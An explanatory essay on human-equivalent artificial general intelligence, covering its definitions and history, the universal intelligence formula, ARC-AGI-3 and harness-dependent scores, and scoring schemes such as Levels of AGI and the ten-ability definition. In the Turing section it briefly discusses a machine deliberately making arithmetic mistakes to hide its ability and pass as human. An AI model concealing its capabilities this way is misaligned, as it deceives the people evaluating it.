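# Human-equivalent artificial general intelligence: the research goal and its prospects in human society

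## What the goal is and where it came from

Human-equivalent artificial general intelligence is an artificial intelligence (AI) system whose breadth and level of ability roughly match a person's, whatever its inner workings. It is a more specific version of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a looser term for any AI system that can handle a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. People disagree about how wide the range has to be and how well the system has to perform. Several large companies say they are trying to build AGI, usually measured against some form of human performance. Whether anyone has succeeded depends on the definition. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a September 2026 account of the dispute, Musser found that AGI had arrived several years earlier by some older definitions, while others require faculties that current systems still lack.

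### Models, agents and benchmarks

Most of the systems at issue today have a language model at their core. A language model is a neural network, which is a program made of many simple adjustable units. Its developers first train it to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text, repeatedly adjusting the units to make the predictions more accurate. Then they train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. To predict well across the whole range of human writing, a network has to learn a good deal about the world. Finishing a sentence about the boiling point of alcohol, for example, takes some chemistry as well as some grammar.

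An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and acting on its surroundings. Given a faulty program, a plain language model suggests a fix. An agent edits the files, runs the program, reads the error message and tries again. Much of the difference comes from the harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions.

The harness makes it hard to say how capable the model itself is. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people will use. They acknowledge the drawback that the same model is rated more intelligent once someone builds a better harness around it.

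A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare systems with each other and sometimes with humans. Some popular benchmarks were originally exams for people, such as the American bar exam for lawyers. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explained in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* (2024) that a machine with a good score on such an exam can't necessarily do what a person with that score could do. The exam tests a few abilities, which in people tend to come with many untested ones, like noticing that a client has left something out. A machine can have the tested abilities without the others, or the questions may have been in its training text.

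### Breadth and level

Narrow AI does one kind of job. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, played only chess. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026) lists many other examples, including programs that predict the shape of a protein, transcribe speech or match photographs of the same face. General AI can move between jobs, including jobs nobody prepared it for.

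Breadth (how many kinds of task a system can handle) and level (how well it handles them) are separate dimensions, so narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence don't form a single ladder. Musser's example is a pocket calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic and useless for anything else. The first large language models, by contrast, would attempt almost anything a user could put into words, but mostly did it badly.

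Much of the disagreement over whether AGI has arrived comes from people judging it on different dimensions. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, judges it by breadth. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he told Musser. In 2023 he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig had already announced that AGI had arrived, arguing that the language models of the day could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas thinks language is special because a system that has mastered it can take on an open-ended set of requests. In people, though, other abilities can survive the loss of language. Brain damage can destroy someone's speech and leave them able to do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean division between language and reasoning.

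Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, is unpersuaded for a different reason. Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not have to read the entire internet first; it would learn better than people do from far less reading. This test concerns how efficiently a system acquires its abilities, so a system could match a person at every task and still fail it.

Human equivalence requires both breadth and human-level ability. An early language model is broad enough to meet Agüera y Arcas's condition but falls far short of a competent adult at most of what it attempts. A calculator exceeds human ability, but only at arithmetic. Researchers describe a system's capabilities as jagged when some are far above human level and others are below it, a difference that a single average score hides.

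### Equivalent, human-like, conscious, superintelligent

"Human-equivalent" describes what a system can do, while "human-like" describes its manner or how it works inside. A program that prepared tax returns as well as an accountant, but by a process no accountant would recognise, would be equivalent to an accountant at that task without being like one. A chatbot that makes charming small talk but doesn't understand tax is human-like only in manner. Burnell and colleagues base their whole scheme on this distinction, measuring what a system accomplishes and staying neutral about the mechanism.

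Consciousness is a separate question. A conscious system would have experiences, meaning that it would feel like something to be that system. This may matter a great deal for how people ought to treat it, but it does not determine whether the system can do work such as accounting.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every field. Agüera y Arcas complains that many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence, or are really asking whether the machine has a soul. The early AGI researchers did expect machines to surpass people eventually, and Ben Goertzel, who did more than anyone to spread the term, calls the human level "an arbitrary point". But human-level AI and superintelligence are different things to build and to live with, even if AI stayed at the human level only briefly before surpassing it.

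### Turing's game and the Dartmouth summer

All of these distinctions were already causing problems in 1950. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) considered the question "Can machines think?" too vague to be worth discussing and replaced it with a party game. In the game's first form, a man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who types questions to both and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and the question becomes whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. The machine is therefore measured against a man playing the same role. Later in the paper, a man takes the woman's part against the machine, which is closer to what most people now mean by the Turing test.

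Turing forecast that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. This was a prediction about progress, although people often treat it as a definition of success. It came true later than he forecast. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges in five-minute conversations took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time.

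A win in this game is evidence partly of ability, since the interrogator can ask about almost anything, and partly of a human-like manner. One of Turing's sample questions is to add 34957 to 70764. The reply comes after about thirty seconds and is 105621, which is wrong by a hundred. Turing later explains that a machine playing the game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose, because perfect accuracy would give it away. A machine that is better than people at sums therefore has to hide it, so the game tests for being human-like as much as for being human-equivalent. Turing also recognised that a machine might do something that should be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. Turing called this objection very strong and replied only that it need not worry anybody if a machine does manage to play well, so failing the game is weak evidence that a machine cannot think.

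Turing discussed consciousness in response to Geoffrey Jefferson, a professor who had declared in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing replied that, taken to its extreme, this view implies that one can be sure a machine or another person thinks only by being that machine or person. He wrote that people instead rely on "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He accepted that there is a mystery about consciousness but denied that anyone had to solve it before asking what machines could do.

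The typed messages also separated a person's intellectual abilities from their physical ones, so that nobody would mark a machine down for its appearance. Turing hoped that machines would eventually compete with people "in all purely intellectual fields", and most later definitions of AGI have also covered only intellectual abilities.

Five years later, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) gave the field its name and a programme in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. They proposed a two-month study by ten men, based on the conjecture that a machine could in principle simulate "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence". The group would try to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans and improve themselves. McCarthy and his colleagues expected a significant advance on at least one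 of these within the summer. They thought the main obstacle was that nobody yet knew how to write the programs, and they were less worried about the limits of the computers.

Bender reads the proposal as a sales pitch. In her account, "artificial intelligence" was a label used to present a set of unrelated projects to a funder as one, and calling the central claim a conjecture meant the proposers didn't have to support it. The topics do vary widely, from networks of artificial neurons to the role of randomness in creative thought. But a grant application can be a sales pitch and also state a real aim, and the aim here is unusually broad. The proposal does not specify how good the machines should be, or compared with whom.

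### The narrow turn and a new name

The founders were still confident in 1965, when Herbert Simon, another pioneer of the field, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the Dartmouth proposers, expected machines that could read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. When no such machines appeared, funders pressed for useful applications, and by the 1990s most researchers were working on separate problems where they could show results. Goertzel told Musser that anyone who still talked about building machines that really think got a reputation as "a nutcase".

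Minsky's list included book-learning, manual work and social maneuvering, but the manual work soon dropped out. Calculation turned out to be easier for computers than physical tasks like turning a doorknob, a pattern called Moravec's paradox. Mitchell told Scientific American that once this was clear, common definitions of AGI narrowed to cognitive tasks, and then to whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

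The phrase "artificial general intelligence" first appeared in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), which warned about the arms races that molecular manufacturing might set off. Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, used it to mean systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that can stand in for a human mind in nearly any industrial or military operation, from running a mine to planning a battle. They could be modelled on the brain but did not have to be, and they did not have to be conscious, as long as they could replace people. This worried Gubrud because people restrain war by getting tired, going home and resisting senseless fighting.

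Gubrud's paper also uses the phrase "human-equivalent AI" and gives a reason to doubt that anyone will stop there. "Merely to reproduce human intelligence is thus probably to surpass human capability," he wrote. A machine with an engineer's abilities needs no sleep, has direct access to databases, and doesn't require a twenty-year education, and a factory can make many copies of it. He also thought it realistic that AI would develop through unexpected forms and bypass human equivalence. The argument is good, but he doesn't separate the abilities of each machine from the amount of work that many machines can do. Ten thousand copies of a competent engineer could get through work that no single engineer could, but each would still have only an engineer's abilities. Much of the economic stakes depends on the machines' speed, number and cost, which human-equivalent ability doesn't determine.

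Hardly anyone in AI noticed the paper. A few years later, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI under the working title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought would cause controversy. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls emailing friends for a better title. Shane Legg, a former employee, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel dates this to "2002 or so", while Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, say 2001. In both accounts, the coinage was independent of Gubrud's. Goertzel had rejected "strong AI", partly because philosophers already used it for a claim about machines having minds, and partly because calling something like Deep Blue "weak AI" seemed insulting.

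Goertzel and Pennachin (2007), in *Artificial general intelligence*, presented AGI as a research field distinguished by its explicit aim of engineering general intelligence in the short term. The definition that Burnell and colleagues quote from the book covers self-understanding, self-control, solving varied problems and learning to solve new ones, with no reference to people. The two origins of the term therefore gave it different meanings. Gubrud's AGI is a substitute for human workers and soldiers, while Goertzel and Pennachin's is a versatile learner that isn't defined by a human level of ability. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, told Scientific American that the label was a pejorative because it implied that everybody else's research was trivial, when much of that "narrow" work on games later helped the field advance.

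Commercial work on AGI began early. According to the note on the editors in Goertzel and Pennachin's book, Goertzel was already leading a team to develop and sell AGI technology when it came out. Legg later co-founded DeepMind, now part of Google. OpenAI wrote AGI into its charter in 2018. *AGI*, a short briefing from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, also lists xAI and DeepSeek among the companies that have said they intend to build AGI.

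People adopted the term AGI without agreeing on what it means. In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) point out that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has said he has no "one-sentence, pithy definition", and they argue that companies choose whichever definition suits their finances. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) notes that OpenAI's president offered no definition or test when he announced an "AGI era" in September 2026. Hanna and Bender conclude that the term refers to no particular technology. That is hard to dispute as a description of how executives talk, but someone might still be able to define AGI precisely enough to check a system against the definition. Lawmakers have reasons to want such a definition, because some official AI policies already refer to AGI and what they cover depends on what the term means.

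The questions to answer about human-equivalent AGI are what exactly the standard is, why anyone would aim at it, and what a system would need to take part in human society.

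## What makes intelligence general

Goertzel and Pennachin described AGI as a versatile learner but gave no way to measure versatility. In 2007, the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a formula that rates an agent by how well it does across every environment a computer could simulate. In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed rating systems by how efficiently they learn. The two measures can rank the same systems differently. Chollet's proposal has led to a benchmark on which AI companies now compete.

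### Doing well in every environment

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) start from the idea that a more intelligent agent is better at reaching its goals across many different environments. They call anything that chooses actions an agent, including a human pressing keys on a keyboard. The environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing.

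In one example from Legg and Hutter, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and wins a dollar for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, the player should always guess one. If they are biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change its guess. Nobody has to explain the goal, because the player can discover what earns the reward. This matters to them because they want a definition of intelligence that also covers agents without language.

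The full measure, as Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, write it, is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

The agent is π, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence. E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1, and μ is any one of them. V is the average total reward the agent can expect from interacting with μ forever. K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. Σ denotes the sum over every environment in E.

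The term 2 to the power of −K(μ) is a weight that halves with every extra bit of complexity. Legg and Hutter need unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments, and they give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A complicated polynomial also fits these four numbers but continues with 58, which would be marked wrong on an intelligence test.

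Suppose there were only three environments, with these invented complexities and rewards:

| Environment | Shortest program | Weight | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin guessing | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Maze | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Trading game | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Universal intelligence | | | 0.241 | 0.244 | 0.066 |

Agent A's total is 0.9 × 1/4 + 0.1 × 1/8 + 0.1 × 1/32, or about 0.241. Agent B is moderately good at everything and scores only slightly higher than A, which is good only at guessing coins. Agent C's abilities are as uneven as A's, but it does well in the most complex environment, so it scores little more than a quarter as much as A. A and B get almost the same score with very different abilities, so a machine with the same universal intelligence as a person would not necessarily be equivalent to that person.

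Nobody can compute the exact measure, because it covers infinitely many environments and depends on K, the length of each environment's shortest program. To be sure that this length is 40 bits, someone would have to rule out every shorter program, including those that are still running and might yet produce the environment. This can't always be done, because no procedure can always tell whether a program will eventually stop (the halting problem). Legg and Veness therefore built an approximation. They generated random programs in a language with a handful of instructions, used each program as an environment, discarded those that ran too long, and averaged the agent's rewards. Random generation gives shorter programs more weight, because each extra bit halves the chance of drawing a particular program.

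The approximation still depends on the choice of programming language. A language built around lists can describe list-handling environments in short programs, so agents that are good with lists score higher. In the toy case, a language in which the trading game took 2 bits and coin guessing took 5 would swap the scores of A and C. Legg and Veness acknowledge that no language is the natural choice. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The weighting is a serious problem for human equivalence because the formula gives almost no weight to skills such as negotiating rent. Simulating that negotiation would take an enormous program, since the program would have to simulate the landlord too.

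### Learning efficiently

Universal intelligence is measured by the rewards an agent earns, regardless of how it became able to earn them, so learning is valuable for the rewards it eventually brings. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that soon finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn with one that explores for 80 turns, averaging 0.2 per turn, and then earns 1.0 every turn. After 100 turns, the first agent has earned 90 and the explorer 36. After 1,000 turns, the explorer is ahead, with 936 to the first agent's total of about 900.

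Chollet's 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it learns new skills over some range of tasks. The definition takes into account the system's prior knowledge, its experience and how much the new tasks differ from those it has met before.

Suppose Ann and Bob reach the same standard at an unfamiliar board game, Ann after 10 games and Bob after 1,000. They would get the same score on a test at the end. On Chollet's account, Ann is much more intelligent because she needed a hundredth of the experience, provided they started with the same relevant knowledge. If Ann had already played a million games of a close variant, her 10 games would be weak evidence of how well she learns, and Bob might be the better learner. Joscha Bach makes a similar point when he complains that language models have to read the whole internet. Developers can improve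 a system's skill by training it more, so a high score alone can't show whether the system learns well.

Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which makes benchmarks based on his account. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical paper on its latest benchmark, defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". This adds a comparison with humans to Chollet's definition, making it a standard of human equivalence in learning rather than in skills already acquired.

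### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The foundation's earlier benchmarks were static puzzles. The test-taker saw a few pairs of coloured grids, worked out the rule that turned one grid into the other, and applied it to a new grid. Each puzzle had its own rule, which was supposed to make memorising useless. Then the foundation gave some of the puzzles to Google's Gemini 3 as plain numbers, without mentioning the benchmark. In its reasoning, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, which matches the benchmark's colour code. Gemini had evidently seen a lot of ARC material in training, so its score no longer showed how well it handled unfamiliar problems.

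ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games, 110 of them private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can use at most a few keys, an undo button and clicks on individual cells. The player gets no instructions and isn't told what counts as winning, so they have to work out the rules and guess the goal by trying things. Each game has a series of levels that combine earlier lessons. To keep prior knowledge roughly equal, the designers used only ideas they expect every player to know, such as that objects persist, bounce and block each other. They left out letters, numbers and conventions like green for "go".

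To set the human baseline, the foundation paid more than 450 members of the public to play in 90-minute sessions at a test centre in San Francisco. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, participants received about $130 each plus $5 for every game they finished, and had one attempt at each game. About ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two people completed. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among players who finished it. The foundation originally used the second-best player's count, but found that one lucky early choice could then determine the baseline.

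An AI system's score on each level is the square of the ratio of the baseline to its own number of actions. If the median player needed 10 actions, a system that takes 20 gets 25 per cent and one that takes 100 gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, because the opening level is a tutorial that a player can sometimes pass by chance. A system can gain a little credit for beating the baseline on one level, but its overall score can't exceed 100 per cent.

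The foundation says humans can solve all the games. This is true of people collectively, but individual players completed only 145 of 342 attempts on the 25 public games. All ten players finished the easiest game, while only 2 of 14 finished one of the hardest. The baseline for each level excludes players who didn't finish it, so a perfect score matches a composite player who never gets stuck rather than a typical participant.

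The scoring also leaves out important kinds of efficiency. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that it doesn't count internal computation, so a model can compute for any length of time between moves without lowering its score. The action count also excludes what a model learned in training, which on Chollet's account should matter a great deal. Similarly, counting Ann's ten games leaves out her earlier experience. Keeping most of the games private makes it harder to train on them directly, but a developer could still train a model on thousands of imitations.

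### Astra's two scores

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 per cent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives those two newer models scores of 0.43 and 0.18 per cent. OpenAI's later release announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported a score of 99.9 per cent for the new model and described the benchmark as saturated.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* confirms that figure and also reports a score of 62.7 per cent for the same model. The difference comes mainly from the harness. In the foundation's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it gets long. The two scores also come from different reasoning-effort settings, but a large gap remains when the settings match. At high effort,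 Astra scored 54.8 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter. At low effort, it scored 17.5 and 98.0 per cent.

Astra beat the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels and used about half as many actions on average when its reasoning was preserved and its effort was set to the maximum. Chollet's foundation found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person or better. The foundation had expected people to keep their lead in action efficiency even after machines could finish the games. Human attempts are still far cheaper. The 99.9 per cent run cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 for each of 55 games, compared with about $13 for a human attempt.

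Is the intelligence in the model or in the whole system? The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* credits the harness in its headline, but the harness can't have produced the score alone. Before Astra's release, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the same kind of change for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, where it only tripled a low score.

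What a harness contributes also matters. Researchers at Duke University built one around three of the public games, and it raised the score of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of another game. On yet another game, the model scored 0 with or without the harness. The foundation distrusts such results because they partly measure the intelligence of the harness's designers. The Provider Adapter, however, contains no strategy for the games. It lets the model keep its train of thought, as every human player in San Francisco did, so the 99.9 per cent seems the fairer figure for a comparison with people. The Standard harness is still useful for comparing models from different companies on equal terms, and the foundation believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with that harness too.

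In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) goes further and argues that intelligence always belongs to an individual together with its tools. On this view, testing a tool-using model without tools is like testing a literate person while forbidding them to write. That is a good reason to test whole systems, as Burnell and colleagues also recommend, but it makes the human side of the comparison harder to define. A person with access to Astra could also finish the games. Anyone who calls a system human-equivalent has to say which tools the system and the person each have.

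The foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI, and it warned at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the benchmark would not prove it. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of life, and they don't test whether a system retains what it learned when it moves on to other work. Under the foundation's definition, learning simple games as efficiently as people do is necessary for AGI but not sufficient, because a system that can do so might still fail to learn many other things.

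### Do AI abilities rise together?

A good score on one test reveals more about other abilities when those abilities tend to go together, as they largely do in people. Psychologists have known since Charles Spearman's work in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and they call this pattern "general intelligence". They usually measure it by finding the single weighted combination of test scores that accounts for the most variation between test-takers. This common factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation.

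Krakauer did the same for AI, with language models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. Nineteen models had scores on all five main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. One factor accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in scores. Part of this is because newer models are better at nearly everything. Similarly, vocabulary would correlate with running speed among children aged five to fifteen, because older children are better at both. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the common factor still accounted for 77 per cent.

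The "fall" in Krakauer's title is a decline between generations. The factor accounted for 92 per cent of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77 per cent among those released in the following six months. Krakauer attributes this to companies beginning to specialise after following the same approach of bigger networks and more text. This is plausible, but each group contains only seven models. A second factor, separating long chains of reasoning from breadth of knowledge, seems to appear in still later models, but there are only four of these, too few to confirm it.

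Krakauer also argues that the common factor hides trade-offs, because the scores mostly correlate negatively once the factor is subtracted. This evidence is weak because the five tests contribute almost equally to the factor. Subtracting it is therefore close to subtracting each model's average score, which leaves remainders that sum to roughly zero. With five tests, this alone would produce an average correlation of about −0.25, close to the −0.24 that Krakauer found.

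One common factor explains most of the differences between models on these tests, a larger share than it explains in people. But all five are written tests with easily marked answers, and the factor predicts performance on other tasks poorly. GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics, when its low scores on ARC-AGI-3 puzzled OpenAI. A person who could do such mathematics would probably not get stuck on the first level of a simple game.

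### Are people general?

All of this treats people as the example of general intelligence. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that they are no such thing. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A general intelligence would be able to do, or learn to do, any task at all.
2. Evolution shaped human abilities for the tasks that mattered to survival, such as seeing, moving and planning.
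3. Outside that range, even the most talented and best-trained people do badly. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, yet ordinary programs beat him easily, so he is good at chess only by human standards.
4. People seem general to themselves because they can't perceive their own blind spots.
5. Human intelligence is therefore specialised, and any definition of AGI that treats it as general contradicts itself.

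Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited amounts of all three and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Goldfeder and colleagues have the stronger argument. A home computer with unlimited time and memory could also compute anything computable, so Hassabis's test doesn't identify anything special about people.

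The chess example is less convincing as evidence that human intelligence is not general. People play chess poorly compared with machines, but they can still learn it, along with thousands of other games that evolution never prepared them for. This breadth is why people seemed general in the first place. The argument is stronger when applied to all possible tasks, most of which no person could begin to learn.

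*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that whether an agent counts as general depends on how often each kind of task comes up. Averaged over every possible task, all learning methods do equally well, because whatever helps with some tasks hurts with others. Anything that learns well must therefore suit some tasks better than others. People, for example, understand hints but fail at long sums. The same agent can meet the standard for AGI if it faces only a task it is good at, and fail if it faces only one it is bad at. The paper concludes that "this system is AGI" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the mix of tasks, the measure of success and the resources allowed.

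The theorem is correct, but many useful standards also depend on the choice of tasks. Whether someone is a good driver depends on the roads, and a driving test is still useful because it concerns the roads people actually use. Majumdar accepts that a learning problem becomes well defined once the mix of tasks is fixed, though it is then no longer universal, but human-equivalent AGI never had to be universal. Majumdar also argues that arbitrarily small changes in the mix can stop a system from qualifying as AGI, but the proof requires a change larger than the failure rate the standard allows. If the standard allows failure on one task in twenty, a system that had passed every task would still meet it after one task in fifty was replaced.

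Goldfeder and colleagues expect the objection that they are only arguing over a word. They reply that words matter when they name a field's goal, because people who think of humans as general may try to copy humans and miss more useful kinds of machine. That argument is about what to build and doesn't show that the human standard is meaningless. Their alternative, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, is an AI that can learn to outperform people at anything people can do and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. It too is limited to a chosen set of tasks, and they leave open how to decide which tasks are useful.

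"Human-equivalent" is at least more accurate than "general", since it identifies where the tasks come from, but it does not specify which humans. Majumdar points out that people differ in age, schooling, culture and the tools they have, so a machine has no single human level to match until someone chooses whose performance to use.

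## Which humans set the human level

Whether a program diagnoses skin diseases at the human level depends on which humans it is compared with. Shown a photograph of a rare rash, the median adult would suggest seeing a doctor, and a well-educated adult might rule out sunburn. A dermatologist would often name the disease, and a dermatologist working with a pathologist, a laboratory and the patient's records would name it even more often. A program that is right half the time is far above the median adult and well below that team.

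The speaker also has to decide which tasks count, what tools the person and the program may use, and how to combine the scores into one verdict. Two people who agree on every fact about the machines can still disagree about whether AGI exists because they made these choices differently.

### From the median adult to all experts together

The median adult is a very low standard for some tasks and a high one for others. Most adults can't translate Portuguese or read an X-ray, so a system that is bad at these tasks would pass. But nearly everyone can recognise a friend's voice or remember what happened at breakfast. Using a well-educated adult instead raises the standard for school subjects but barely changes it for these everyday tasks.

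Matching an expert in each field is much harder, because no person does it. A system at this level would have a wider range of expertise than anyone who has ever lived, even if it never outperformed a specialist in their own field. Matching all experts working together is harder still, since experts divide up work and catch each other's mistakes. No single engineer can design an airliner, so a system that could would be equivalent to a company, which is closer to superintelligence than to a person.

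*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, combines several of these standards and rates performance separately from breadth. An "Emerging" AGI does at least as well as an unskilled person on a wide range of non-physical tasks. A "Competent" AGI reaches the median of skilled adults on most such tasks, an "Expert" one the 90th percentile, and a "Virtuoso" one the 99th. A "Superhuman" AGI outperforms everyone. Skilled adults are those who have the skill in question, so for an English essay they are people fluent in written English.

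The reference human therefore changes with the task. An average translator sets the level for translation, and an average bookkeeper sets it for bookkeeping. Hardly anyone is both, so a Competent AGI, despite its modest name, would have a wider range of skills than any human.

*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) reports that the scheme rated the leading language models of its time as Emerging and no system as Competent. Krakauer, however, reports that it rated them as "Competent" narrow AI and not as AGI. Most of the discrepancy arises because the scheme rates narrow and general performance separately, so a model could be Competent at writing short essays but only Emerging as a general system.

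### Ten abilities at ten per cent each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) counts an AI as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It scores systems from 0 to 100 per cent, where 100 per cent means AGI. The paper explicitly rejects the combined knowledge of all educated people as the standard. It also separates its definition from economic ones, because a narrow product like the iPhone can earn billions.

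Their list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies most of the intelligence tests given to individuals. Over about a century, psychologists gave people many mental tests and looked for groups of tests on which the same people tended to do well. The resulting theory is a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) summarises a version with 16 broad abilities, including smell, touch and bodily movement. Hendrycks and colleagues left out the physical ones because they wanted to test the mind, not its sensors and limbs. They ended up with ten abilities, each worth 10 per cent.

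| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in algebra or calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that fits several constraints | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reverse a list after adding a number to it | 2 | 4 |
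| Long-term memory storage | Recall yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Match a shape to a rotated copy | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Respond to a signal as fast as possible | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5's total is a simple sum:

$$9 + 10 + 10 + 7 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 4 + 6 + 3 = 57$$

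Adding the scores lets a strength make up for a weakness, so GPT-5's perfect score in mathematics offsets its zero for memory storage. If a system were instead scored by its weakest ability, GPT-5 would get zero. Hendrycks and colleagues lend some support to this stricter approach by comparing a mind to an engine held back by its worst parts. They warn that their total can mislead, since a system could score 90 per cent while being unable to store new memories, and they recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

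Intermediate rules can be erratic. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores as fractions and takes the tenth root, also gives GPT-5 zero. If its memory storage score rose from 0 to 1 out of 10, the geometric mean would jump to 49 per cent, while the sum would rise only from 57 to 58.

The zero also depends on how the designers divided the mind into abilities. In the 16-ability version of the theory, storing and retrieving long-term memories is a single broad ability. If the two were merged, GPT-5 would score 4 points out of 20 for memory, which would raise its lowest score from zero to 20 per cent even though it would be just as forgetful. Its average across nine equally weighted abilities would be 61 per cent.

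The points within each ability can be just as debatable. GPT-5's retrieval score of 4 out of 10 combines 4 out of 6 for producing ideas fluently with 0 out of 4 for avoiding false statements. Planning is worth 1 per cent of the total score, the same as reacting quickly to a signal and a quarter as much as transcribing speech. Few employers would weight these skills that way. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable, and say they chose equal ones to prioritise breadth.

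A score of 100 per cent represents someone who has mastered every tested area, which takes much more than a degree. The sample questions ask for the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the value of an integral, and many successful lawyers would miss all three. A deaf lawyer would also lose most of the points for auditory processing and might score zero under the weakest-ability rule, but nobody would conclude that this lawyer lacked general intelligence. Many people whom everyone accepts as generally intelligent would therefore fall short of a perfect score, which makes it a sufficient standard at best.

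*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the definition with fixing its ten abilities in advance, so that a company can't pass by reporting only the abilities its model is best at. But it also points out that the definition doesn't specify whether a system must be able to start work unasked or only perform well when prompted.

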